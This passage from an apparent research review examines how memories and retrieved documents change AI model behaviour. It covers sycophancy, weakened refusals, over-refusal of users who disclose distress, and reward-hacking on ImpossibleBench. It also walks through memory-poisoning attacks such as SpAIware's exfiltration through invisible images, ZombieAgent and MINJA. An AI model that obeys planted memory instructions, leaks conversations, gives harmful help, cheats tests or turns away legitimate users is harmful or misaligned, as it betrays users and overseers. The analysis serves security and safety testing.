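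The researchers also examined the models' internal activity and found that a trait stored in memory shifts it in the same direction as an explicit instruction does, and draws attention away from the details of the task. A memory such as "The user is impatient" can therefore act much like an instruction to hurry.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, ran this test on six models using existing memory systems: A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and the personal agent OpenClaw. In their detailed results, the average failure rate was 39% without memory and between 61% and 76% with it, depending on the system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate rose from 23% to between 77% and 91%. GPT-5.1's rose much less, from 29% to between 37% and 49%.

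The introduction to the same paper describes a rise from 5.1% to over 50%, which makes the effect look far larger. The 5.1% does not fit the detailed results, where every model failed at least 22.9% of the time without memory, and the paper itself calls the memory-free rate "already non-negligible". The detailed figures are safer to use. Averaged over the six models, memory at most doubled the failure rate, although it more than tripled the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

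All 30 of the detailed percentages are whole multiples of 1/35, which would be very unlikely if each came from 105 separate scenarios. Each may come from only 35, in which case one scenario changes a result by almost three percentage points. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too wide for this to matter, but the smaller gaps for GPT-5.1 could be partly due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues used these results to argue for MemGate, a filter designed to keep unsuitable memories out of the context. They also found that memories can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, which is more serious than a badly chosen setting.

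### Why the figures differ so much

The reported effects range from no significant change to failure in almost every case. Zhang and colleagues reused the 400 PersistBench cases on leakage and sycophancy, so the same models can be compared on the same material. Pulipaka and colleagues pasted the memories directly into the context, while Zhang and colleagues sent them through the four memory systems.

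| Model and failure | Pulipaka and colleagues, one reply | Zhang and colleagues, range over four systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, leakage | 33.5% | 29.5–38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, sycophancy | 95.5% | 35.5–43.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, leakage | 7.5% | 12–17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, sycophancy | 63% | 47.5–53.5% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the leakage rates are similar but the sycophancy rates differ by more than 50 points. This is probably not because the memory systems left some memories out, since that should have reduced leakage at least as much as sycophancy. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories very similar to the request, leakage disappeared but some sycophancy remained.

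The graders are a more likely cause. Pulipaka and colleagues used Kimi-K2-Thinking and Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and the two models may differ in when they classify a polite, agreeable reply as sycophantic. A sycophancy rate is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the grader and a check against human judgement. Comparing rates with and without memory is more reliable, provided that the same grader scores both. Zhang and colleagues report an average sycophancy rate of 19% without memory and 40–45% with it.

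The choice of model matters too, but no model does well on every test. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in the study by Jain and colleagues, and its sycophancy rate rose only from 2.5% to about 8% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Its successor GPT-5.2 had the lowest leakage and sycophancy rates in PersistBench, yet it switched to the user's answer on 41% of the moral questions in MIST. A good score on one benchmark does not predict good scores on the others. These models predate GPT-6, so the exact rates may not hold for current assistants.

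The choice of requests is probably the largest source of variation. All these studies focus on situations where a memory could do harm, and none estimates how often such situations arise in ordinary use. Suppose that 2% of a user's requests touch on a stored mistake or an irrelevant trait, and that 40% of the replies to those requests go wrong because of it. The failure rate would be 40% on a benchmark made up of such requests, but 0.8% in a sample of everyday traffic. At that lower rate, someone who sends 90 queries in two weeks, like the students in the study by Jain and colleagues, would get a bad reply about every three weeks.

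## How memories and documents affect refusals of harmful requests

Pre-release safety tests measure refusals more than anything else. A tester sends a model many requests for help with things like fraud, weapons or self-harm, and counts how often it helps. In most of the published experiments, adding memories or documents changed that count, though by very different amounts, and sometimes the model became more cautious. A test run without memories or documents may therefore misjudge the risk of misuse once the model has them.

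### The same requests with and without memories

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced PS-Bench, which tests whether ordinary memories change a model's refusals. It has 750 harmful requests in eight categories, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. Ten simulated users have long, harmless chat histories about their work, hobbies and plans. A memory system reads a user's history and retrieves three memories for each request. The model answers each request once with those memories in its context and once with the same instructions but no information about the user.

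An automated judge marks a reply as harmful if it accepts the request's premise, follows the instruction and gives details that someone could act on. The ranges below cover five memory systems: LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU.

| Model | Harmful replies, no memories | Harmful replies, with memories | Self-harm requests, no memories | Self-harm requests, with memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 5% | 11–17% |
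| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 16% | 17–22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 4% | 10–20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 2% | 6–12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 1% | 20–40% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases as 15.8% to 243.7%, but these are relative to each model's memory-free baseline. The smallest is GPT-4o-mini's rise of 3.7 percentage points with Mem0, and the largest is DeepSeek-V3.2's rise of 21.9 points with LDAgent.

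Memories also changed which model looked safer. With no memories, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave far fewer harmful replies than GPT-4o-mini. With LDAgent's memories, it gave slightly more (30.9% versus 28.1%). A company that had chosen DeepSeek-V3.2 for its results without memories would have lost that advantage after adding LDAgent's.

The exact rates deserve less weight than the direction of the effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and the other three models from 2025, so current assistants may behave differently. Some of the requests are also mild, such as an invitation to insult a politician. The histories come from a dataset of conversations between two people, with the assistant put in place of one of them. In one stored memory, the user plans a hike with the assistant and their dogs. Such memories may make a model act more like an obliging friend than notes from real chatbot conversations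 would.

### Intent legitimation

Guo and colleagues use the term "intent legitimation" for the failure in which harmless personal details lead the model to infer an innocent purpose behind a harmful request. In one of their examples, a user asks how to alter equipment for an illegal purpose. GPT-4o-mini refuses when it has no memories, but when it has memories about hiking, cycling and camping, it treats the request as a creative project and offers suggestions.

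To find out which memories matter, the researchers added conversations about irritability, depression, illness, money trouble or loneliness to the users' histories. Harmful replies rose mainly in request categories that matched the added theme, such as financial crime for money trouble, and stayed level or fell in the others. With GPT-4o and LDAgent, the average rate of harmful replies across all categories rose only from 28.6% to 29.2%, as we would expect if a theme affects only the requests it matches.

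This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared the enlarged stores with no memories, not with the same users' stores before the additions. Each theme also had only two users, so some of the pattern may be due to those particular users.

The memories in the examples also fit the theory only loosely. Hiking and camping have little to do with altering equipment. For one self-harm request, Mem0 retrieved vague memories such as "Learned lots of techniques", yet GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies to self-harm requests rose from 5% to 14.3% with Mem0. Perhaps any personal details make a model more accommodating, and matching ones have a larger effect. Running PS-Bench with another user's memories could test this, as Pulipaka and colleagues did in their sycophancy tests by swapping memories between cases.

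Without memories, Qwen3-8B's internal representations of harmful requests resembled those of other malicious requests, but adding memories moved them towards those of harmless requests. This fits intent legitimation, but adding any harmless text to a request might have the same effect, and the analysis did not test for that.

Harmful replies also became more common when the software retrieved more information. With GPT-4o-mini and LDAgent, the rate rose from 25.1% with one memory to 31.2% with ten. Adding a description of the user's personality to the usual three memories raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6% with LDAgent and from 28.7% to 35.4% with MemOS. A test that includes saved memories but omits this description could therefore miss a good part of the effect.

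A test with only one user's store could also give misleading results. The researchers wrote another 1,986 harmful requests to fit the lives of the ten users. Without memories, Qwen3-235B gave harmful replies to 11.4% of them, about the same as for the ordinary requests. With MemOS, the rate was 29.3%. It was 40.8% for Deborah, who had lost relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and 15.9% for Evan, whose chats were mostly about daily routines. Their memories explain only part of this gap, because their requests also differed. Even without memories, the rate was 15.8% for Deborah's requests and 6.6% for Evan's.

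### Warning the model about its memories

Guo and colleagues also tried a fix that doesn't change the stored memories. Before the model answers, the software uses a separate prompt to identify any retrieved memories that could make the request seem acceptable. If it finds any, it uses another prompt to generate a short reminder not to use personal details to excuse an unsafe request, then adds the reminder to the context.

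| Memory system, with GPT-4o-mini | Harmful replies | Harmful replies with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| MemU | 28.5% | 19.4% |
| A-Mem | 29.7% | 24.1% |

The researchers conclude that intent legitimation is a major cause of the damage, since countering it restores most of the lost safety. But two of the three rates ended up below the 23.1% that GPT-4o-mini scored with no memories. A fix that only cancelled the effect of memories should return the rate to about 23.1%. The reminder probably makes the model more cautious in general, which would reduce harmful replies whatever their cause.

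That caution could lead an assistant to refuse someone who says they feel hopeless, just when they need help. The prompt used to generate the reminder lists expressions of distress and hopelessness among the things the model should refuse to engage with, and allows gentle redirection only after a clear refusal. The researchers tested whether the assistant could still recall facts about its users, but not whether it began to turn away people who needed help.

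MemOS and MemU maintained their recall, but A-Mem's recall score fell from 30.0 to either 24.4 or 21.2 (the paper's tables disagree). 21.2 is more likely, because the paper also gives 24.4 as A-Mem's original score on a different measure, so that figure may be a copying error.

### Personal details can also cause refusals

Tests on newer models showed the opposite effect. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models on 176 multi-step tasks that require tools, each in a harmful and a harmless version. Some runs began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel. Others began with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

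Most models did slightly less harmful work and refused more often with the biography, and the extra sentence often strengthened these effects. GPT-5.2 refused 48.9% of the harmful tasks with no biography, 52.8% with the biography and 59.1% with the added sentence. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

DeepSeek-V3.2 became much less safe with memories in PS-Bench, but here its refusals of harmful tasks rose from 47.7% to 56.8% with the plain biography. The biography was the same for every task and matched none of them, so intent legitimation gives no reason to expect more harm, but it also doesn't explain why refusals rose. Perhaps a stiff self-introduction followed by a malicious request looks like an attempt at manipulation. Yildirim also acknowledges that a biography typed into a request is a poor stand-in for a memory store.

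The added caution also increased refusals of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of them with no biography, 38.1% with it and 46.0% when the user also mentioned a mental health condition. An assistant that remembers such a disclosure could give that user worse service for months, and the change would look like an improvement in a test that contains only harmful requests. Documents can cause the same problem. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that decline harmless questions when the retrieved text contains harmful passages.

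This doesn't show that newer models are immune to bad effects from ordinary memories. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that stronger Claude models cheated more with memory on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating. However, ImpossibleBench tests honest work, not refusals. PS-Bench needs to be rerun on current models.

### Harmful requests with retrieved documents

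Answering with the help of a retrieval store is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether RAG makes a model safer when the documents are safe, using eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions. For each question, a keyword search picked the five best matches from about 20 million Wikipedia paragraphs, and the researchers told the model to answer only from those.

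Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies 0.3% of the time without documents and 9.2% of the time with them. Two automated judges checked the retrieved documents for harmful answers and flagged only 5.3% of the sets. With the other 94.7%, which counted as safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time.

| Model | Unsafe replies, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
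| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies the model gave when it was given safe documents. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as turning a description of police methods into advice on evading the police. In others, it added dangerous details from its own training, despite being instructed to use only the documents.

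Gemma-7B seems unaffected by safe documents mainly because it was bad at using them. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the text it was given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused only 3.8% of those questions and got the most right, so its low rates of unsafe responses are better evidence of safety.

### Documents that contain the answer

In that experiment, a document counted as unsafe only if both judges agreed, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained part of an answer. The experiment also didn't test unrelated documents for comparison, which would show whether the topic mattered or just the extra text.

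Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these possibilities in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They wrote harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles can answer, and asked 346 of them under four conditions: with no documents, with an article that contains at least part of the answer, with articles on the same topic that don't contain it, and with random articles on subjects such as gardening. They supplied the articles directly, so a poor search could not make a model look safe. Another model checked that the answer was present or absent as intended.

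Their main table gives the share of replies that contained the specific harmful information in the reference answer:

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
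| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy, not harm. A reply can match the reference answer but read like an encyclopedia entry, and a wrong answer can still encourage someone to do something dangerous. The researchers also had three automated judges rate each reply, and counted it as unsafe if at least two flagged it.

By that measure too, every model did worst when the documents contained the answer. When the articles were on the same topic but didn't contain the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe replies about as often as with no documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. Random articles led to the fewest unsafe replies overall.

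A document that contains the answer to a harmful request weakens refusals by far the most, while one that is merely on the topic weakens them only in some models. In a real document store, the total harm also depends on how common each kind of document is. In An and colleagues' test, unsafe documents were about four times as likely as safe ones to draw an unsafe reply from Llama-3-8B, but they were so rare that 82% of the model's unsafe replies came with safe documents.

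Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) also found evidence that models differ. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, they gave eight open models web pages that were relevant to a harmful request but argued against it, such as safety warnings. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with an opposing page, and 2.91 with pages that supported the harmful act.

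Three models appear in both studies, and their results are consistent. With opposing pages, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 1.76 to 1.93 and Gemma-3-12B's didn't rise. Among commercial models, the effect was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.61.

The model's answers were also more harmful when it fetched a page in response to the harmful request (an average score of 2.66 over all relevant pages) than when the researchers pasted the same text into the prompt (2.47). A tester who pastes in documents that the product would fetch with a tool may therefore underestimate the harm.

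### Information, intent or length

Stored text can give the model information it didn't have, which explains most of the damage from articles that contain the answer. It can't explain the failures in PS-Bench, where memories of hikes and pets contain no dangerous information, or Qwen's unsafe replies to articles without the answer.

Results for unrelated text count against another possible explanation, that safety training weakens as the context grows. Random articles made the models in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests safer, and Nawal and colleagues' average was 1.72 with off-topic web pages, close to the 1.80 without a page.

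But Indira Saravanan and Fraser had told the models to answer only from the documents, so a model with an article on gardening could reply that the answer wasn't there, which tells us little about whether it was willing to help. The random articles were also shorter in the one example the paper prints in full, at about 8,300 characters compared with 33,900 for the articles on the same topic. These tests show that a few pages of unrelated text need not weaken refusals, but a year of conversations is much longer. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which reports unstable refusals in agents with long contexts, has a more suitable design because it pads the context to a chosen length with random text, unrelated prose or relevant articles.

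The third possible explanation is that the model misreads the user's intent. This fits the theme results in PS-Bench, and An and colleagues suspect that relevant documents may similarly make a topic seem free of safety concerns. Nawal and colleagues favour a slightly different explanation, that words about a dangerous topic bring out the model's existing knowledge of it. When they masked those words in the opposing pages, the models went back to refusing.

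The existing experiments can't easily separate these last two accounts, because a memory that matches a request usually supplies both an excuse for asking and the relevant words. A test could pair a request about tax fraud with each of two memories. "The user watched a documentary about tax fraud" mentions the topic but gives no good reason for asking, while "The user trains auditors" gives a reason without naming the topic. If the auditor memory weakens refusals more, the cause is probably a wrong inference about the user's intent, and if the documentary memory does, the cause is probably the words themselves.

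My best reading of the evidence would be a mixture, with missing information mattering most for documents and misread intent for memories.

### When automated judges disagree

All these rates depend on automated judges, which don't always agree. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two judges each flag 17 of 100 replies, with 10 replies in common. They agree on 86 of the 100, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 72, so kappa is only about 0.5.

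Indira Saravanan and Fraser found something similar. Two of their judges, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, agreed with a kappa of 0.66, but ShieldGemma's kappa with each of them was below 0.5. All three flagged between 14% and 20% of replies, but their rates differed greatly by category. On fraud and scams, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of replies and WildGuard 16.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, not fraud, so a bank that relied on it alone could conclude that its assistant never helps fraudsters.

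The choice of judge can change the size of a measured effect, even when the same judge scores both sides of the comparison. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), two judges scored the same medical answers before and after a safety measure. The improvement was 24.7 points by one judge's scores and 13.1 by the other's, and agreement between the judges was low, with a kappa of 0.19. Agreement can be much higher, as in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), where three judges reached a kappa of 0.75 on 9,450 replies.

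An and colleagues used only Llama Guard 2 to judge the replies, so the direction of the rise they report, from 0.3% to 7.9%, is more trustworthy than its exact size. Guo and colleagues also used a single judge, but its verdicts matched human ones on 96.3% of a sample of 160 replies.

Stored text can mislead the judge as well as the model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that harmless Wikipedia documents make automated judges more likely to give a verdict of "safe". In *LongGuard* (2026), the share of unsafe content that judges caught fell from 76% to 25% as harmless text lengthened the input from about 250 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A judge that reads the whole context may therefore miss the most violations when the store is fullest, which would make the assistant look safer than it is.

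But a judge that isn't given the stored text can't detect when a diet plan is dangerous because the user has a history of anorexia. A reasonable compromise is to score each reply twice, once on its own and once with the few relevant stored entries, and have a person read the cases where the verdicts differ.

The tester also needs to know what produced each refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by filters that check the request beforehand or the reply afterwards. On one set of 97 harmful requests, the provider's filter blocked 18.6% of those sent to Claude Opus 5 before the model could finish a reply. If such a filter reads only the latest request, it will block the same requests regardless of what is in the memory store. The product's overall refusal rate could then look steady even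 though the model behind the filter has become easier to persuade.

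## Memory injection, from ChatGPT in 2024 to later attacks

In memory injection, an attacker gets false facts or instructions written into a user's memory store so that they affect later sessions. Many security researchers call this memory poisoning. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, and the planted text can take effect long after it was written.

### False memories in ChatGPT

In May 2024, Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outsiders could make ChatGPT save false memories. His account on Embrace The Red covers three ways to do this, through a connected Google document, an uploaded image or a web page.

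The document listed things to remember. When Rehberger referred to the file in a conversation, ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and used them in a new conversation. The image worked too. Rehberger could plant dozens of memories at once, and he found that a simple prompt injection could also delete all the real ones.

Injecting a memory through a web page was harder. ChatGPT read the page but refused to use its memory tool. Rehberger first suspected a fixed rule that blocked the tool once a conversation contained untrusted text. But after he changed his approach, ChatGPT sometimes saved the memory, so the refusal probably came from a model's judgement.

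A fixed rule gives the same result every time, but a model may refuse an attack on one attempt and follow it on the next. An attack that works one time in 20 has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so a few failed attempts give a tester little evidence that the attack doesn't work.

An attentive user could have caught these attacks by noticing the "Memory updated" message. Later attacks tried to remove even this sign.

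### How a memory could leak later conversations

In June 2024 Rehberger reported a more serious version. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how it worked in ChatGPT's Mac app:

1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains the attacker's text.
2. The text persuades ChatGPT to save an instruction as a memory.
3. The software adds this memory to the context of every new conversation.
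4. ChatGPT follows the instruction and includes an image from the attacker's server in its replies. When the app requests the image, it also sends the server what the user and ChatGPT have written.

The image could be invisible, so the user might notice nothing after the first day.

The weakness in the fourth step was older than ChatGPT's memory. Rehberger had reported it in April 2023, and in December OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to load, but only the web version used it. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps launched in 2024 with the same gap. Memory meant that a leak once limited to one conversation could continue through all the later ones.

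OpenAI's September 2024 fix to the Mac app closed the route by which the data left, but a web page or document could still write to the memory store.

Blocking data from leaving ChatGPT protects the user's secrets, but it doesn't stop false memories from being stored. Suppose a web page plants the memory "The user's bank has a new fraud hotline", with the attacker's phone number. Three months later, the user notices a strange payment and asks ChatGPT whom to call, and ChatGPT could give them the attacker's number. This attack works without any data leaving ChatGPT, so the September fix would not stop it.

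An app update also may not remove instructions that are already in the memory store. If an attacker later finds another way to send data out, an old instruction might become useful again. A tester therefore needs to check separately whether outside text can enter the store, whether it changes later replies, and whether data can leave, because the first two problems may remain even when data can't leave.

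### A safety issue or a security flaw?

OpenAI closed the May report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it did not consider the problem a security vulnerability. Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand why, so any defense of the decision is partly guesswork.

One possible defense is that nobody had broken into an account or bypassed a permission check. The memory tool worked as intended, but the model followed a request from the wrong source. Developers reduce such errors mostly through training, which rarely eliminates them, so a security team could not resolve the report with a simple patch. The user also saw a notice and could delete the false memory.

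Rehberger replied that an outsider could change or erase a user's stored data without permission. Security teams normally treat this as a loss of integrity, whatever the cause. He also suggested controls that don't depend on the model's judgement, such as asking the user before deleting all memories.

Rehberger has the stronger case. A company would not dismiss unauthorized changes to a customer database because a persuasive email had caused them. OpenAI also later adopted a fixed rule to separate memory from some outside content, which suggests that it came to value ordinary security controls. But the "model safety" label still captures something important, because the success of these attacks depends partly on the model. A new model can therefore make an old test result obsolete even if the memory software stays the same.

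### ZombieAgent

The security company Radware tested OpenAI's newer protections in 2025. Its *ZombieAgent* describes two rules. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it used a connector, which is a link to a service such as Gmail. It also could not open web addresses that an attacker had planted in its memory.

The first rule prevented a chat that had used a connector from then using memory, but a chat that had read memory could still use a connector. Shared files could also still create and change memories.

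Radware used a file to plant a rule in ChatGPT's memory that made it read an email from the attacker before answering the user. The instructions for stealing data were in the email, so someone who checked the memory store would have found the rule but not the instructions. Another planted rule made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user shared, so there would be more to steal later.

Radware also found a way around OpenAI's limits on sending data out. In a separate demonstration, it altered a user's stored medical history and got ChatGPT to give harmful advice. As with the false fraud hotline, the harm did not depend on sending data out.

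Radware reported its findings on 26 September 2025. Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI restricted which links from emails the agent could open. If that was the whole fix, OpenAI had again limited how data could leave ChatGPT without preventing attackers from planting text in its memory.

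Bugcrowd's confirmation is good evidence that the attack worked. Radware's claim of a "100% success rate" for one version is less informative, because the company doesn't say how many attempts it made and sells protection for AI agents. Using a connected app in ChatGPT can now create memories, so a tester should not assume that the 2025 separation between connectors and memory still exists.

### What an attack rate counts

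Academic papers attach percentages to these attacks, but the percentages often measure different things. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, separate three steps:

- The injection rate is the share of attempts that get the planted text into the store.
- The retrieval rate is the share of planted entries that the software later puts into the context.
- The activation rate is the share of those cases in which the assistant then does what the attacker wanted. The paper calls this the adversarial usage rate.

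If each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous step, the share of attempts that succeed from start to finish is

overall success = injection rate × retrieval rate × activation rate

GhostWriter is an attack on assistants that read their users' email and calendars. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) report in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that it injected about 98% of its false entries, but that about 60% later activated.

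The researchers tested five memory systems, each with four models. They gave each assistant a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then sent it a malicious email or invitation, for example one that politely introduced a new colleague who should receive copies of all contracts. Later, the user made an ordinary request, such as sending a contract to a client. The researchers wrote 16 such scenarios and ran each five times.

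The paper describes the 60% as the activation rate "after retrieval", so an overall figure also needs the retrieval rate. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this averaged about 94%, which gives

0.98 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.55

Multiplying only the two headline figures would give 59%. The lowest retrieval rate, 57% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, would lower the result to about 34%.

These estimates are rough because they combine averages from different models and memory systems. Activation was above average with the two models that had the 94% retrieval rate, so 55% is probably too low for them. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the researchers counted activations as a share of all attempts. If they did, 60% would already be the overall rate.

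The 98% injection rate is not very surprising, because most of these memory systems save nearly everything they read, and an email about a new colleague is what an office assistant should remember. The only systems below 100% were Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite text before saving it and sometimes lost the planted part. A high injection rate mainly shows that the software doesn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones.

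GhostWriter also shows why an ordinary prompt-injection test isn't enough. Torres and colleagues tried a standard prompt injection on the same systems. It worked 92% of the time against ExpeL and occasionally against MemoryOS, but almost always failed against the others. Yet ExpeL was the least vulnerable to GhostWriter, with activation rates of 28–63%. ExpeL stores examples of past actions instead of facts, which may make it more likely to copy a command but less likely to treat a false statement as true.

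### MINJA and the records already in the store

MINJA (Memory Injection Attack) works against an assistant whose users share one memory store. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that an ordinary user could plant records in that store just by asking questions.

In their medical example, the attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now under patient B. The assistant looks up patient B and saves the exchange as an example for future use. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter explanations, until the saved questions look normal. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the assistant retrieves these examples and copies their reasoning. The doctor may then see the wrong patient's prescriptions.

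Across six combinations of assistant, model and dataset, the average injection rate was 98.2% and the average attack success rate was 76.8%. The researchers first submitted all the attack questions, usually 15, whether or not each one worked. They then counted how many of a separate set of ordinary questions got the attacker's answer. The 76.8% therefore already includes any failures of injection and retrieval, so multiplying it by the injection rate would count the injection failures twice.

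| Assistant and task | Injection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, swapping patients (GPT-4) | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Medical records, swapping drugs (GPT-4) | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping (GPT-4) | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions (GPT-4) | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions (GPT-4o) | 100% | 68.9% |

News reports often shorten this to "over 95%" and "over 70%". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* also attributes the results to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Those models come from a different paper, which questioned how well MINJA would work in practice.

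*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) argues that Dong and colleagues tested MINJA under idealized conditions, because their stores held few genuine records. The medical assistant started with four, and the other two started with none. Dong and colleagues did mix in harmless questions from other users, but none concerned the patient or product under attack.

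Sunil and colleagues used 50 differently worded attacks to try to make a medical AI assistant confuse two patients. They first ran the test with an empty memory store, then repeated it with six genuine records, two of which were about the targeted patient.

| Contents of the store at the start | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
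| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records, more attack questions | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records, more attack questions | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Genuine records seem to weaken the attack in two ways. They take up space in the context that planted records could fill, which is why the attack became more effective when the software retrieved more records. They also give the model correct examples to follow. In the last row, the attacker had sent four questions, which would add four planted records to the six genuine ones. Retrieving ten records would then return the whole store, yet GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the store started empty.

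This result is less reassuring for assistants that paste all of a user's memories into the context. Planted entries are then included automatically, so only the second kind of protection remains. A personal store may also contain nothing that contradicts a planted entry, such as a false phone number for the user's bank when the user has never mentioned the real one.

The study is too small for its lower figures to replace MINJA's. It used a single pair of patients and only two to four attack questions at a time, while Dong and colleagues usually used 15. Its software also measured similarity by counting the letters and digits that differ between two questions. This favors genuine questions that mention the same patient number, and a search by meaning could give different results. Some of the percentages, such as 6.67%, can't come from exactly 50 attempts, and the paper doesn't give the number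 of attempts used to calculate each one.

The difficulty of an attack depends less on the total number of records in the store than on how many genuine records resemble the question. Sunil and colleagues expect attacks to be much harder in a real hospital, where the store could hold millions of records, but a newly admitted patient may have no genuine records that resemble the question.

Dong and colleagues also found that genuine records can weaken the attack, though the effect was smaller and varied by task. As the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in the patient-swapping test, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% in the drug-swapping test. It barely changed in the shopping test.

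MINJA also needs a shared store. The building firm's project notes from the earlier example would qualify, but an individual's ChatGPT memories normally would not. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting controls whether OpenAI may use a person's content for training. It doesn't put one user's saved memories into another user's context.

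### Attacks on newer models

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested models from 2026 using a way of writing to memory that almost everyone has. A user asks an assistant about a document, such as a news article or a legal filing, and text planted in the document is meant to create a false memory about the user. They used 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Of the memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences and beliefs, and 200 were meant to change how an agent carries out tasks.

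The table shows results for the 200 task-related memories. The injection rates are for models that write their own memories. A related request is on the same topic as the planted memory.

| Model | Injection rate | Retrieval rate, related request | Activation rate, related request | Activation rate, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% |
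| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 11% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the best at keeping these memories out, but it acted on 60% of those that reached its context. A company that switched its assistant to Claude but kept its old memory store could therefore still be at risk from entries another model accepted. Claude was also less resistant to false preferences and beliefs, with an injection rate of 64%.

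The software around the model also affects how often it accepts false memories. GPT-5.5 accepted nearly every false memory in a set-up that imitated ChatGPT, but fewer in set-ups that imitated Claude and Gemini. These set-ups differ in how they display documents, describe the memory tool and mark untrusted text. An injection rate measured for GPT-5.5 in one product therefore may not apply to another product that uses the same weights.

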